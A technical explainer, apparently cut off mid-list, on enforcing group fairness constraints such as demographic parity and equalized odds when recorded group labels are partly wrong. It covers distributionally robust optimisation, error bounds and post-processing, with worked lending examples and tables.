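# Distributionally robust optimisation for group fairness when some group labels are wrong

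## Fairness constraints and wrong group labels

Group fairness research in machine learning studies whether a model's decisions about people affect different groups equally, such as men and women or people of different races. Researchers usually express fairness as a requirement on rates. For example, a lender's model must approve about the same share of applicants from each group. To check or enforce this requirement, the lender needs a record of each applicant's group, and such records are often partly wrong. A model can therefore meet the requirement for the recorded groups but violate it for the true groups.

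Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is one remedy for wrong group labels. The modeller assumes a limit on how wrong the labels may be, then trains a model that satisfies the fairness constraint in every case within that limit. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat, because a model that must satisfy the constraint in many cases is less free to fit any one of them.

### Comparing groups by their rates

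A binary classifier gives one of two answers about each person. For example, a lender might use one to approve or refuse loans. The lender knows some features X of each applicant, such as income and debts. The outcome Y is 1 if the person repays and 0 if they default, and the classifier's answer Ŷ is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Suppose 1,000 people apply and we know how every loan would turn out, which a real lender could not know.

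| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay | 600 | 100 |
| Would repay, and approved | 540 | 70 |
| Would default, and approved | 60 | 30 |
| All approved | 600 | 100 |

Demographic parity compares approval rates. Group A's is 75% and group B's is 50%, a gap of 25 percentage points.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two criteria that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, the share approved among people who would repay. Here the rates are 90% and 70%, a gap of 20 points. Equalized odds also compares false positive rates, the share approved among people who would default. This rate is 30% in both groups, so the classifier fails equalized odds only because of the gap in true positive rates.

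The criteria can give very different results. The base rate (the share of people whose true outcome is positive, here repayment) is 75% in group A and 50% in group B. A perfect classifier would therefore approve 75% of group A and 50% of group B, violating demographic parity by 25 percentage points while satisfying both of the other criteria exactly. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity. They add that a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages matched, and that this can happen unintentionally when the training data include few members of one group.

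All three criteria have the weakness that a trivial classifier, which gives everyone the same answer, satisfies them. For example, a lender that refuses all applicants has rates of zero for every group, so there are no gaps. A fairness method has to do better than a trivial classifier to be useful.

The choice of summary measure also matters. *FairBalance* (2021) describes a common one, the average odds difference, which averages the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. Gaps of plus and minus ten points would average to zero, so a zero shows equalized odds only if the true positive gap is also zero. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compares groups by ratio instead of by difference. A lender that approved 2% of group A and nobody in group B would have a gap of only two points but a ratio of zero. In the table,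 the ratio of approval rates is two thirds, below the four-fifths threshold of the legal literature's "80% rule".

US law used to give lenders a clearer reason to watch such numbers. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules on credit discrimination, removed the "effects test" from those rules and stated that the underlying statute does not recognise liability for policies with unequal effects (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. Two organisations challenged the change in federal court on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups that represent them.

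The lender can't avoid these problems by deleting the group column. Hardt and colleagues explain that other features often predict group membership, so a model can treat groups differently without seeing the label. The lender needs the label to check whether the model does this.

### Training under a constraint

To train a classifier is to choose its parameters, written θ, so that its mistakes on past data are as few or as mild as possible. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, write fair training as a constrained problem:

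minimise f(θ) subject to g_j(θ) ≤ 0 for every group j.

The function f(θ) is the average loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. Each g_j(θ) is a fairness constraint, a requirement that some rate be nearly equal across groups. It is the average of a fairness quantity h over the members of group j:

g_j(θ) = E[ h(θ, X, Y) | G = j ],

where G is the true group, the one a person belongs to.

For demographic parity, h is the decision for an applicant (1 if approved, 0 if refused) minus the overall approval rate. Its average within a group is the group's approval rate minus the overall rate. The overall rate in the example is 70%, so g_A is 0.05 and g_B is −0.20, and the constraint fails for group A. The constraint forbids only group rates above the overall rate, but if no group is above it, none can be below it, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates.

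That reasoning fails once the lender allows a tolerance, α, for how far a group's rate may exceed the overall rate. Subtracting an α of 0.05 from each g_j lets group A just pass, but group B also passes with a rate 20 points below the overall rate. A small group barely moves the overall rate, so this upper limit does little to protect it.

Wang and colleagues require that no group's true positive rate fall more than α below the overall rate, so the overall rate minus the group's rate minus α must not exceed zero. The overall true positive rate in the example is 610 out of 700, or about 87%. With α at 0.05, the constraint's value is about 0.12 for group B, which fails, and about −0.08 for group A, which passes. For false positive rates they reverse the sign, so that no group's rate may exceed the overall rate by more than α.

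One technical step remains. A true positive rate is an average over the repayers in a group, while g_j is an average over the whole group. Wang and colleagues bridge this by choosing h as follows, with c standing for the overall true positive rate minus α:

- h = ½(c − 1) for a repayer whom the classifier approves
- h = ½c for a repayer whom it refuses
- h = 0 for a defaulter.

The group average then equals half the group's base rate times (c minus the group's true positive rate). The average shrinks, to about 0.03 for group B, but keeps the same sign, and the constraint depends only on the sign.

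### Where wrong group labels come from

Everything above conditions on G. What the lender has is the recorded group, written Ĝ: the label in the data, possibly wrong.

A few wrong group labels can greatly distort the measured gap in approval rates, and the distortion depends on who is mislabelled as well as how many. Suppose the records place 20 members of group B in group A, and 20 members of group A in group B. Group B's miss rate, the share of a true group's members who are recorded in another group, is then 10%. Its false-inclusion rate, the share of people recorded in a group who do not belong to it, is also 10%. Only 4% of all records are wrong. If the classifier refused all 20 people missing from group B and approved all 20 wrongly included in it, the recorded approval rates would be 72.5% for A and 60% for B. The measured gap would be 12.5 points, half the true gap of 25 points. If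 the classifier had instead approved the 20 missing people and refused the 20 wrongly included, the measured gap would be 37.5 points.

Wang and colleagues note that survey participants may hide their group because they fear disclosure or discrimination, and may distort their answers about religion, politics or sexual orientation to make them socially acceptable. These errors tend to run away from the stigmatised answer. Labels can also become outdated, as when a neighbourhood has changed since a census ten years ago. Celis and colleagues add recording mistakes and the contestable choices people make when cleaning data on race or gender.

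Inference is the other large source of wrong labels, and it is hard to avoid in lending. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids US lenders to ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in a credit transaction, with exceptions that include certain self-tests. A lender that wants to compare groups on car loans or credit cards therefore often has to guess each applicant's group. One established method combines surname and address with census data to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. Postcodes can stand in for social class, and when the data are photographs, a separate classifier can guess gender or race from the face.

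Home loans fall under the opposite rule. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask for an applicant's ethnicity, race and sex when the loan is to buy or refinance a main home. If the applicant declines to answer, the lender must note all three as far as possible "on the basis of visual observation or surname". The resulting data mix applicants' own answers with loan officers' guesses. A separate literature studies how often such guesses are wrong.

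Wrong group labels harm methods that rely on them, though how much varies with the data. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) tested a technique that compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples while keeping groups balanced. On one image dataset, the fairness gap rose from 15.73% with clean group labels to 38.48% with 50% label noise. Even with noisy labels, the technique still tended to produce fairer models than compression that ignored groups.

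### Measuring how far apart two groups are

Wang and colleagues use total variation distance to measure how much the recorded group differs from the true one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Suppose the true group B has 200 people, of whom 50% have low incomes, 30% middle incomes and 20% high incomes. The records wrongly leave out 20 of them, 14 with low incomes and 6 with middle incomes, and wrongly include 20 people from outside the group, all with high incomes. In the recorded group B, 43% of people therefore have low incomes, 27% middle incomes and 30% high incomes.

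| Income | True group B | Recorded group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

An event can be any combination of outcomes. The probability of "low income" differs by 0.07 and that of "low or middle income" by 0.10. No event differs by more, so the distance is 0.10. With a finite list of outcomes, a quicker way to calculate the distance is to add up the absolute differences for each outcome and halve the sum. The distance is also the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, seven points move from low to high and three from middle to high.

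If the 20 newcomers had matched the 20 missing people in income, the distance in this table would have been zero, even with just as many wrong labels. In practice, the comparison covers every feature and the outcome together. "The classifier approves this applicant" is then also an event, provided that the decision depends only on those features, so the distance is useful for fairness constraints on approval rates.

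### Planning for the worst case

Ordinary optimisation treats its data as known. Robust optimisation represents an unknown quantity by a set of possibilities, called an uncertainty set, and finds the decision with the best worst-case result. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Soyster's 1973 work. They also report the standard complaint that a plan built around the worst single outcome can be too cautious to use.

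DRO is less cautious than planning for the worst single outcome, because it plans for the worst average outcome under any probability distribution in a chosen set. An early example is Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so sets defined this way contain implausible members. More recent work often starts from a reference distribution, usually the observed data, and includes every distribution within a chosen distance of it. At distance zero, the set contains only the reference distribution, and the problem becomes ordinary training.

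The calculation is like a game between the lender and an imaginary adversary. The lender chooses θ, and the adversary responds with the distribution in the uncertainty set that makes the result as bad as possible. The lender therefore chooses the θ whose worst result is least bad. Kuhn and colleagues call the adversary's half of the problem "nature's subproblem". The worst result depends on how far the adversary can move the distribution. With no limit, the adversary could lower the approval rate of the recorded group B from 60% to zero. If the limit is a total variation distance of 0.10, the adversary can shift only a tenth of the total probability from approved applicants to refused ones, which lowers the rate to 50%, the true rate in the example.

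Wang and colleagues apply DRO's adversary to each group's fairness constraint, rather than to the average loss as in most uses of DRO. They contrast this with earlier work by Hashimoto and others, who assumed there were no group labels and used DRO to make whichever group was worst off do as well as possible.

### Four responses to wrong labels

A lender who knows that some labels are wrong can respond in four ways, each with its own assumption.

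- Train on the recorded labels as they are. This assumes that each recorded group resembles the true group closely enough for the resulting shortfall in fairness to be bearable.
- Use DRO. This assumes an error bound for each group, written γ, which is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the group's true and recorded distributions.
- Model how the labels go wrong. Celis and colleagues, for instance, assume a known table that gives, for every pair of groups, the probability that a member of one appears in the records as a member of the other.
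- Let an adversary choose which labels are wrong. This assumes only an overall error fraction, written η, which is the largest share of all records whose group label may be wrong.

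## Using the recorded labels and accepting a known shortfall

The simplest response to wrong group labels is to enforce the fairness constraint on the recorded groups and state how far the true groups may fall short of it. The lender needs no new algorithm, only an estimate of how often the labels are wrong. It also gives up little accuracy. When Wang and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 50% of the group labels in two datasets, models trained on the recorded groups made about as many prediction errors as models trained on the true groups, but their fairness on the true groups worsened as more labels were corrupted.

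The method includes stating the shortfall. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items for auditors to disclose, on the grounds that how labels are collected or lost changes both the gaps an audit finds and the remedy it recommends. However, an honest statement of the shortfall can be alarming, especially for small groups.

### How far the true groups can fall short

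Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues gives the shortfall a limit. Write ĝ_j(θ) for the average of the fairness quantity h over the recorded group j, and g_j(θ), as before, for its average over the true group. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The classifier satisfies the constraint on the recorded group, so ĝ_j(θ) ≤ 0.
- The values of h for any two people differ by at most 1. This holds for demographic parity, where h is a decision of 0 or 1 minus a constant.
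- The total variation distance between the group's true and recorded distributions is at most γ_j.

It follows that g_j(θ) ≤ γ_j.

To prove this, write g_j(θ) as ĝ_j(θ) plus the difference g_j(θ) − ĝ_j(θ). The first term is at most zero, so it is enough to show that the difference is at most γ_j. Adding a constant to h shifts both averages equally, so we can assume that h lies between 0 and 1. Let p_j and p̂_j be the probabilities of each combination of features and outcome in the true and recorded groups. Then

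g_j(θ) − ĝ_j(θ) = Σ h(θ, x, y) · [p_j(x, y) − p̂_j(x, y)].

This sum is largest when h is 1 for every combination that is more common in the true group and 0 for every other combination. It then equals the difference between the two distributions' probabilities of drawing a combination for which h is 1. The probability of any event differs between the distributions by at most the total variation distance, so the sum is at most γ_j.

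The bound is tight, meaning no smaller number would hold for every h. In the income example, 20% of the true group B but 30% of the recorded group B have high incomes, so the distance is 0.10. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants have high incomes and the lender approves only them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, by recorded group | 240 of 800 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Approved, by true group | 260 of 800 (32.5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

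Demographic parity is perfect under the recorded labels, but the true group B is 10 points below the overall rate of 30%. This is exactly the shortfall the theorem allows under a constraint that no group may fall below the overall rate. The gap between the true groups is 12.5 points, because the true group A is 2.5 points above the overall rate.

The true positive rate can fall short by as much as γ_j divided by the group's base rate, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The h that Wang and colleagues use for true positive rates takes values at most ½ apart, so its average can shift by at most γ_j/2. That average is half the product of the base rate and the shortfall, which gives the bound. In group B, half the applicants would repay, so a distance of 0.10 allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points.

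### From wrong labels to a distance

The lender can't calculate the distance, since that would need the features and outcomes of the true group. But Lemma 1 of Wang and colleagues shows that if the true and recorded groups are the same size, the distance is at most the miss rate, which is easier to estimate.

The proof is a matter of counting. Let both groups have n people, and let k members of the true group be missing from the recorded one. Because the sizes match, k outsiders must have taken their places. Now take any event, such as "has a low income". People whom the records place correctly count the same in both groups and cancel out. The difference in the event's probability is therefore

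(missing people with low incomes − wrongly included people with low incomes) / n.

Both counts lie between 0 and k, so the difference can't exceed k/n, the miss rate. In the income example, k is 20 and n is 200, so the bound is 0.10, which equals the actual distance.

The lemma fails when the recorded group and the true group differ in size. Suppose the records correctly label all 200 members of group B but also label 100 members of group A as group B. The miss rate is zero, but a third of the recorded group is from group A. If the lender approves those 100 people and no true member of group B, the recorded approval rate for group B is 33% and the true rate is zero.

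The general bound is the larger of the miss rate, m, and the false-inclusion rate, q. Correctly recorded people make up a share 1 − m of the true group and 1 − q of the recorded group. Suppose m is the larger rate. Both groups' distributions then contain the distribution of correctly recorded people with a weight of at least 1 − m. Removing a shared part of weight 1 − m leaves a total probability of m in each, so the probability of any event differs by at most m between the two distributions. If q is larger, the same argument gives q. When the true and recorded groups are the same size, m equals q and the result is Lemma 1.

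A group's recorded size normally differs from its true size, because even purely random errors change the size of a small group. In the example, if 10% of all labels flip at random, 20 people leave group B and 80 enter it. The recorded group then has 260 people, and the miss rate is 10% but the false-inclusion rate is 31%. Wang and colleagues generate the label errors in their tests by this kind of random reassignment, so Lemma 1 covers those tests only if the true groups are equally large.

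### What an overall error fraction means for a small group

The lender often knows only the overall error fraction η, and all the errors might concern the same group. Let s be the group's share of the population. If every error removes a member, the miss rate is η/s. If every error adds an outsider, the recorded group grows to s + η and the false-inclusion rate is η/(s + η). Since η/s is always the larger of the two, it is the safe choice for the error bound γ. If removals and additions balance, each rate is at most η/(2s).

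With 5% of all records wrong, the limits are as follows.

| Group's share of the population | Most members missing | Most people wrongly included | Limit on both if the errors balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 5% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If a group's true share of the population is 10%, up to half its members may be missing from the recorded group, or up to a third of the people recorded may not belong to it. A lender usually sees only the recorded share. If that is 10%, up to half of the people recorded may not belong, or up to a third of the true members may be missing. In both cases γ is 0.5, and a guarantee that the group's approval rate is no more than 50 percentage points too low is of very little use. For a group that is half the population, the same error fraction gives a tolerable 10 points.

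Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, prove a similar bound for multiaccuracy, a different fairness requirement under which a model's predicted probabilities must be right on average in every group. A group's error is the average of (prediction − outcome) over the whole population, counting non-members as zero. Replacing true with recorded membership changes only the terms for mislabelled people, each by at most 1, so the average shifts by no more than the share of people mislabelled. A second limit on the shift is the square root of the product of that share and the model's mean squared error. With 5% of people mislabelled and a mean squared error of 0.02, the second limit is about 0.032, which is tighter than the first limit of 0.05.

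An accurate model thus limits the damage that bad labels can do. Small groups still fare worst, because an average of 0.032 over the whole population can be an average of 0.32 within a group that makes up a tenth of it. Bharti and colleagues suggest deploying a model if the bound is below the tolerance, and otherwise pausing to reduce the bound. They reduce it by adjusting the model to be fairer on the recorded groups.

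### When random errors do no harm

Theorem 1 allows for the most damaging arrangement of errors. Random errors do much less harm, and in one setting they do none. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, study people who randomise their own group label before sharing it, to protect their privacy. With two groups, for instance, each person might report the true group with a probability of 90% and the other group with a probability of 10%. Mozannar and colleagues prove that a classifier that uses only the features and not the group label is exactly fair to the recorded groups if and only if it is exactly fair to the true ones. The result covers demographic parity, equalized odds and several other criteria.

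With two groups, the reason fits in a few lines. Let r_A and r_B be the true approval rates, and q_A and q_B the false-inclusion rates. Since the errors have nothing to do with the decisions, people from group A who end up in the recorded group B still have group A's approval rate. Therefore:

- recorded rate of A = (1 − q_A) · r_A + q_A · r_B
- recorded rate of B = (1 − q_B) · r_B + q_B · r_A
- recorded gap = (1 − q_A − q_B) · true gap.

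If one gap is zero, so is the other, unless q_A and q_B add up to 1, in which case the labels carry no information. For more than two groups, Mozannar and colleagues write the same relation as a matrix and show that the matrix has an inverse.

The formula also shows that the equivalence no longer holds once the lender allows a tolerance. With 10% random flips in the running example, the factor is about 0.67, so the true gap of 25 points appears as 16.6, and a recorded gap of 5 points would mean a true gap of 7.5. Mozannar and colleagues warn of this, and add that exact fairness is computationally hard to achieve, so some tolerance is unavoidable in practice. A lender that knows the flip rates can tighten the tolerance to compensate. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) finds that the measurement error grows with both the labelling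 error and the true disparity, and gives an example in which the measured disparity was 0.02 but the true one was above 0.10. Heavy random noise can eliminate the benefit of fair training. In a test on face images in *FairSplit* (2026), most of the fairness gain remained with 10% random flips, but none remained with 30%.

The result of Mozannar and colleagues requires two conditions, either of which can fail. Wang and colleagues summarise it as requiring only a predictor that is independent of the protected attribute.

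One condition is that the decision must not use the recorded label. Mozannar and colleagues construct a counterexample, adapted here to the lender. After 10% of the labels are flipped at random, recorded group B contains 180 true members and 80 people from group A, while recorded group A contains 720 true members and 20 people from group B. The lender approves half of each recorded group but chooses only true members of that group, whom it can recognise from other features. Both groups have a recorded approval rate of 50%, but the true rates are 65% for group B (130 of 200) and 46% for group A (370 of 800).

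The other condition is that the errors are unrelated to the features. Privacy noise satisfies this by design, but labels inferred from the features usually don't. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four postcodes, where group B makes up 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% of applicants. The lender records everyone in the first two postcodes as group A and everyone in the last two as group B. It then approves everyone in the first and third postcodes and nobody else.

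| Share of group B in the postcode | Recorded group | Decision | Approved from A | Approved from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | approve | 90 | 10 |
| 40% | A | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | B | approve | 40 | 60 |
| 90% | B | refuse | 0 | 0 |

Each recorded group has an approval rate of 50%, but the true rates are 65% for group A and 35% for group B. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that, in general, a model can be exactly fair with respect to the most likely group given the features and still be unfair with respect to the true group. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. *ℓBISG* (2026), a paper on predicting race from names, shows that when groups are assigned by surname, the measured rate converges to the assigned group's rate as records are added.

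### Adjusting a classifier after training

Hardt and colleagues' paper on equalized odds also proposed a way to repair a classifier without retraining it, known as post-processing. The lender keeps the classifier's first answer and sets four probabilities of final approval, one for each combination of first answer and group. It chooses them so that equalized odds holds with as few wrong decisions as possible. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, ask when wrong labels in the data used to set these probabilities could leave the classifier less fair than before. They prove that this can't happen under two assumptions:

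- Among people with the same true group and outcome, labelling errors are unrelated to the classifier's first answer.
- For each outcome, the miss rates of the two groups add up to no more than 100%, and neither is 100%.

The second assumption is mild because it only requires the labels to be at least as good as random guesses. Under both assumptions, the gap that remains for each outcome is at most (q_A + q_B) times the original gap, where q_A and q_B are the false-inclusion rates among people with that outcome. When errors are random, the recorded gap is 1 − q_A − q_B times the true one, so the correction may leave the part of the gap that is missing from the recorded data. In the running example, the gap in true positive rates is 20 points. With 10% random flips, 60 of the 150 repayers recorded in group B actually belong to group A, and 10 of the 550 recorded in group A belong to group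 B. The two rates add up to about 42%, so post-processing leaves a gap of at most 8.4 points.

The guarantee depends mostly on the first assumption. Awasthi and colleagues consider it plausible when race is guessed from surname and creditworthiness is judged from income. They also show that a small number of wrong labels can break the guarantee. In their counterexample, both groups are equally large, half of each is qualified, and the classifier accepts 65% of the qualified people in the first group and 60% in the second. The only errors are that 15% of the qualified people rejected from the first group are wrongly recorded in the second, which affects 1.3% of all records. These errors raise the first group's apparent acceptance rate among qualified people to about 69% and lower the second group's to 57%. Post-processing then cuts the first group's true rate to about 54%, so a 5-point gap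 in favour of the first group becomes a 6-point gap in favour of the second.

On real data the results were mixed. Awasthi and colleagues guessed the gender of people in a survey of 1,885 drug users and non-users from two personality scores, and 40% of the guesses were wrong. Using these guesses to post-process a classifier that predicted amphetamine use still reduced the gender gap from 8.5 to 7.6 points among users and from 10.6 to 6.5 among non-users. For cannabis, the gap among non-users rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points, which they attribute to the small sample. In a test on census data, they gave wrong group labels only to people the classifier had misclassified, and the bias rose sharply even at moderate error levels.

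The proof also assumes that there are only two groups and that the lender knows each applicant's true group when it makes the final decision. An employer often knows this, but a US lender is usually not allowed to ask. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2022) extends the method to predicted groups and aims to minimise the worst possible violation.

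### Groups that only resemble the true ones

Some lenders have no group labels and can only enforce fairness on substitute groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes this as an option when law or privacy makes the true labels unavailable. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) tested this approach by adding an adjustable shift to trained classifiers' scores for each substitute group and measuring the effect on the true groups. Most tests concerned accurate coverage, which requires the share of a group that the classifier accepts to match the share whose true outcome is positive. The table gives the average error across the true groups on test data, in percentage points.

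| True groups | Substitute groups | Requirement | No correction | Corrected with substitutes | Corrected with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business size | Number of photos | Accurate coverage | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| 16 world regions | Chain business or not | Accurate coverage | 4.49 | 4.14 | 2.57 |
| Gender | Race | Accurate coverage | 2.82 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| Race | Gender | Accurate coverage | 3.73 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
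| Gender | Race | Equal opportunity | 6.04 | 5.58 | 0.43 |
| Race | Gender | Equal opportunity | 8.66 | 8.53 | 4.71 |

Race and gender are such poor substitutes for each other that Theorem 1 would guarantee almost nothing, yet using one in place of the other removed roughly half of the error for accurate coverage. Equal opportunity hardly improved. Gupta and colleagues suspect it is more fragile because it depends on how outcomes are distributed within the true groups.

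They also give a partial explanation of when substitutes help. Each setting of the classifier's parameters can be treated as a point, so the settings fair to the true groups form one region and those fair to the substitutes form another. They assume that both regions are convex (a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it), that the regions overlap, and that the loss rises equally fast in every direction from its minimum. Enforcing fairness on the substitutes then moves the classifier to the nearest point in the substitutes' region, which can't take it further from the overlap. This move can still make the classifier less fair if the overlap lies far from the best classifier that is fair to the true groups. If the regions don't overlap, both fairness and accuracy can get worse.

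## Requiring fairness for every distribution within the error bound

A lender that trains on the recorded labels can work out how far the true groups might fall short of the fairness constraints, but nothing in the training prevents this shortfall. The DRO method of Wang and colleagues accounts for it during training by requiring each group's fairness constraint to hold for every distribution within the error bound γ of the recorded group's distribution. If the bound is right, the true groups satisfy the constraints.

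Requiring fairness for every distribution within the error bound makes the constraint stricter, by an amount that is easy to calculate for approval rates and true positive rates. If the error bound is 0.05 for every group and a quarter of applicants would repay, almost no classifier can meet a tolerance below 20 percentage points on true positive rates.

### The robust constraint

The lender knows p̂_j, the distribution of features and outcomes in the recorded group j, and assumes that the true group's distribution p_j lies within a total variation distance of γ_j. Wang and colleagues then solve

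minimise f(θ) subject to max E[ h(θ, X, Y) ] ≤ 0 for every group j,

where the expectation is over a candidate distribution p̃_j, and the maximum runs over all candidates within distance γ_j of p̂_j. A candidate may give weight only to kinds of people who exist in the population as a whole.

The guarantee holds because the true distribution p_j is one of the candidates. It lies within γ_j of p̂_j by assumption and contains only people from the population. The average of h over the true group therefore can't exceed the maximum over the candidates, which is at most zero.

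This argument holds however the errors arose, whether they are random, follow from the features, or fall mainly on people whom the classifier refuses. It also holds if the classifier uses the recorded label as an input, which was enough to break the equivalence for random errors. The guarantee does depend on the error bound, and the miss rate is a safe choice for γ_j only if the recorded group is at least as large as the true group. Lemma 1 assumes the two are the same size.

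### What the adversary does to an approval rate

To find the maximum, think of an adversary who may move a share γ of the group's probability. The most damaging move takes it from the people with the lowest values of h and gives it to those with the highest. Kuhn and colleagues state the result as a formula:

worst average = (1 − γ) × (average of h over the highest 1 − γ share) + γ × (highest value of h).

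For fairness constraints, h takes only two or three values, which simplifies the formula. For example, if no group's approval rate may be more than α below the overall rate, r, then h is r − α for a refused applicant and r − α − 1 for an approved one, and the adversary replaces approved applicants with refused ones.

In the first example of wrong labels, the lender approved 120 of the 200 people in the recorded group B, or 60%, and the overall rate was 70%. With α at 0.15, the lowest permitted rate is 55%, so the classifier passes the ordinary constraint. But with γ at 0.10, the adversary can lower the group's rate to 50%, as before, so the classifier fails the robust constraint.

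In general, the lowest rate the adversary can reach is the recorded rate minus γ_j. The robust constraint is therefore

recorded rate of group j ≥ r − (α − γ_j).

This is the ordinary constraint with the tolerance cut from α to α − γ_j. In the example, the tolerance falls from 0.15 to 0.05, and the recorded group B needs an approval rate of 65%. A lender with ordinary fair-training software could get the same guarantee by entering this smaller tolerance for each group.

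If γ_j is larger than α, the reduced tolerance is negative. With α at 0.05 and γ at 0.10, the lender must approve the recorded group B at a rate 5 points above the overall rate, in case the true group's approval rate is lower than the recorded group's.

The same calculation works for an upper limit, under which no group's rate may exceed the overall rate by more than α. The adversary then replaces refused applicants with approved ones, and the tolerance again falls by γ_j.

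Some of this strictness comes from allowing two kinds of error at once. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, give a new proof of the formula that splits the adversary's move into deleting probability where h is low and adding it where h is high. For group labels, the people to delete are false inclusions and the people to add are missing members. A lender who knows that errors run only one way can use a smaller uncertainty set:

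- Suppose 10% of group B hide their membership and nobody claims it falsely. The 200 recorded members are all genuine, and about 22 others are missing. If the lender refused all 22, the true approval rate is 120 out of 222, or 54%.
- Suppose instead that nobody is missing but 20 of the 200 recorded members don't belong. If the lender approved all 20, the true rate is 100 out of 180, or 56%.

Both rates are better than the 50% that the lender must plan for when it knows only the total variation distance.

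The set also contains distributions that no real group could have. Suppose the lender refuses only 10 of 1,000 applicants, and none of the 10 are recorded among the 200 people in group B. With γ at 0.10, the adversary can fill a tenth of group B with refused applicants. That would take 20 refused applicants, but there are only 10. The formula gives a worst approval rate of 90%, although the true rate for a group of 200 can't be below 95%.

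### Why true positive rates cost more

The error bound is a share of the whole group, but only people who would repay count towards the true positive rate. The adversary can place all of the allowed error among them.

For example, a recorded group has 400 people, of whom 100 would repay, so its base rate is 0.25. The lender approves 90 of those 100. If γ is 0.05, the adversary can replace 20 people, and it replaces 20 approved repayers with 20 refused repayers. The true positive rate falls from 90% to 70%, a drop of 0.20, which is γ divided by the base rate.

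The h that Wang and colleagues use gives the same answer, because the adversary can raise its average by γ_j/2, as in the earlier bound on the shortfall. Write b̂_j for the recorded group's base rate, t̂_j for its true positive rate and c, as before, for the overall true positive rate minus α. The robust constraint is then

t̂_j ≥ c + γ_j / b̂_j.

The tolerance therefore falls from α to α − γ_j/b̂_j. If the overall true positive rate is 85% and α is 0.10, the ordinary constraint requires a rate of at least 75% in every group. The robust constraint requires at least 95% in this group, so approving 90 of the 100 repayers is not enough.

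For false positive rates, the error bound is divided by the share of the recorded group who would default, here 0.75, so the tolerance shrinks by about 0.07. Equalized odds constrains both true and false positive rates. The tolerance shrinks more for the rate measured on the rarer outcome, and even when half the group would repay, both tolerances shrink by twice the error bound.

### The smallest tolerance that a bound can certify

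A high recorded rate can offset a large error bound for one group, but not every group can have an above-average rate. Averaging the robust constraint over all groups therefore gives a limit on the tolerance. This limit is calculated from Wang and colleagues' formulation and is not one of their theorems.

For approval rates, every group's recorded rate must be at least r − α + γ_j. Multiply both sides by the group's share of the records and add up the groups. The left side becomes the overall rate r. The right side becomes r − α + γ̄, where γ̄ is the average error bound, weighted by the same shares. The constraints can therefore all hold only if

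γ̄ ≤ α.

In the example, group A's bound is 0.025 (20 of 800) and group B's is 0.10 (20 of 200). Their weighted average is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04, so the smallest tolerance is 4 percentage points.

The average false-inclusion rate, weighted by the recorded groups' sizes, always equals the share of all records that are wrong, which was 4% here. A lender that safely derives its bounds from labelling errors never sets γ_j below the false-inclusion rate. If 10% of labels are wrong, it therefore can't certify a tolerance below 10 points, however good its classifier is.

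Wrong labels can make every group's true approval rate lower than its recorded rate, even though the overall rate is fixed, but only if the recorded group sizes are wrong. Suppose each recorded group has 500 people, with approval rates of 80% for A and 60% for B. If 100 people recorded in B, of whom the lender approved 70, really belong to A, the true rates are about 78% for A and 57.5% for B. Even when the sizes are right, the lender doesn't know which group is worse off than it looks, so it has to protect each of them.

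For true positive rates, multiply each group's constraint by its share of all recorded repayers before adding. The result is

γ̄ ≤ α × (overall base rate).

If γ is the same for every group, it can be at most α times the overall base rate. The table gives the smallest tolerance in percentage points.

| Average error bound | Approval rate | True positive rate, 50% would repay | True positive rate, 25% would repay | True positive rate, 10% would repay |
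|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

A tolerance of 100 points permits anything. The problem is therefore worst where the positive outcome is rare, as it often is in hiring or disease screening.

Some classifiers escape these limits because the adversary has nothing useful to do. Under a lower limit on approval rates there are two exceptions:

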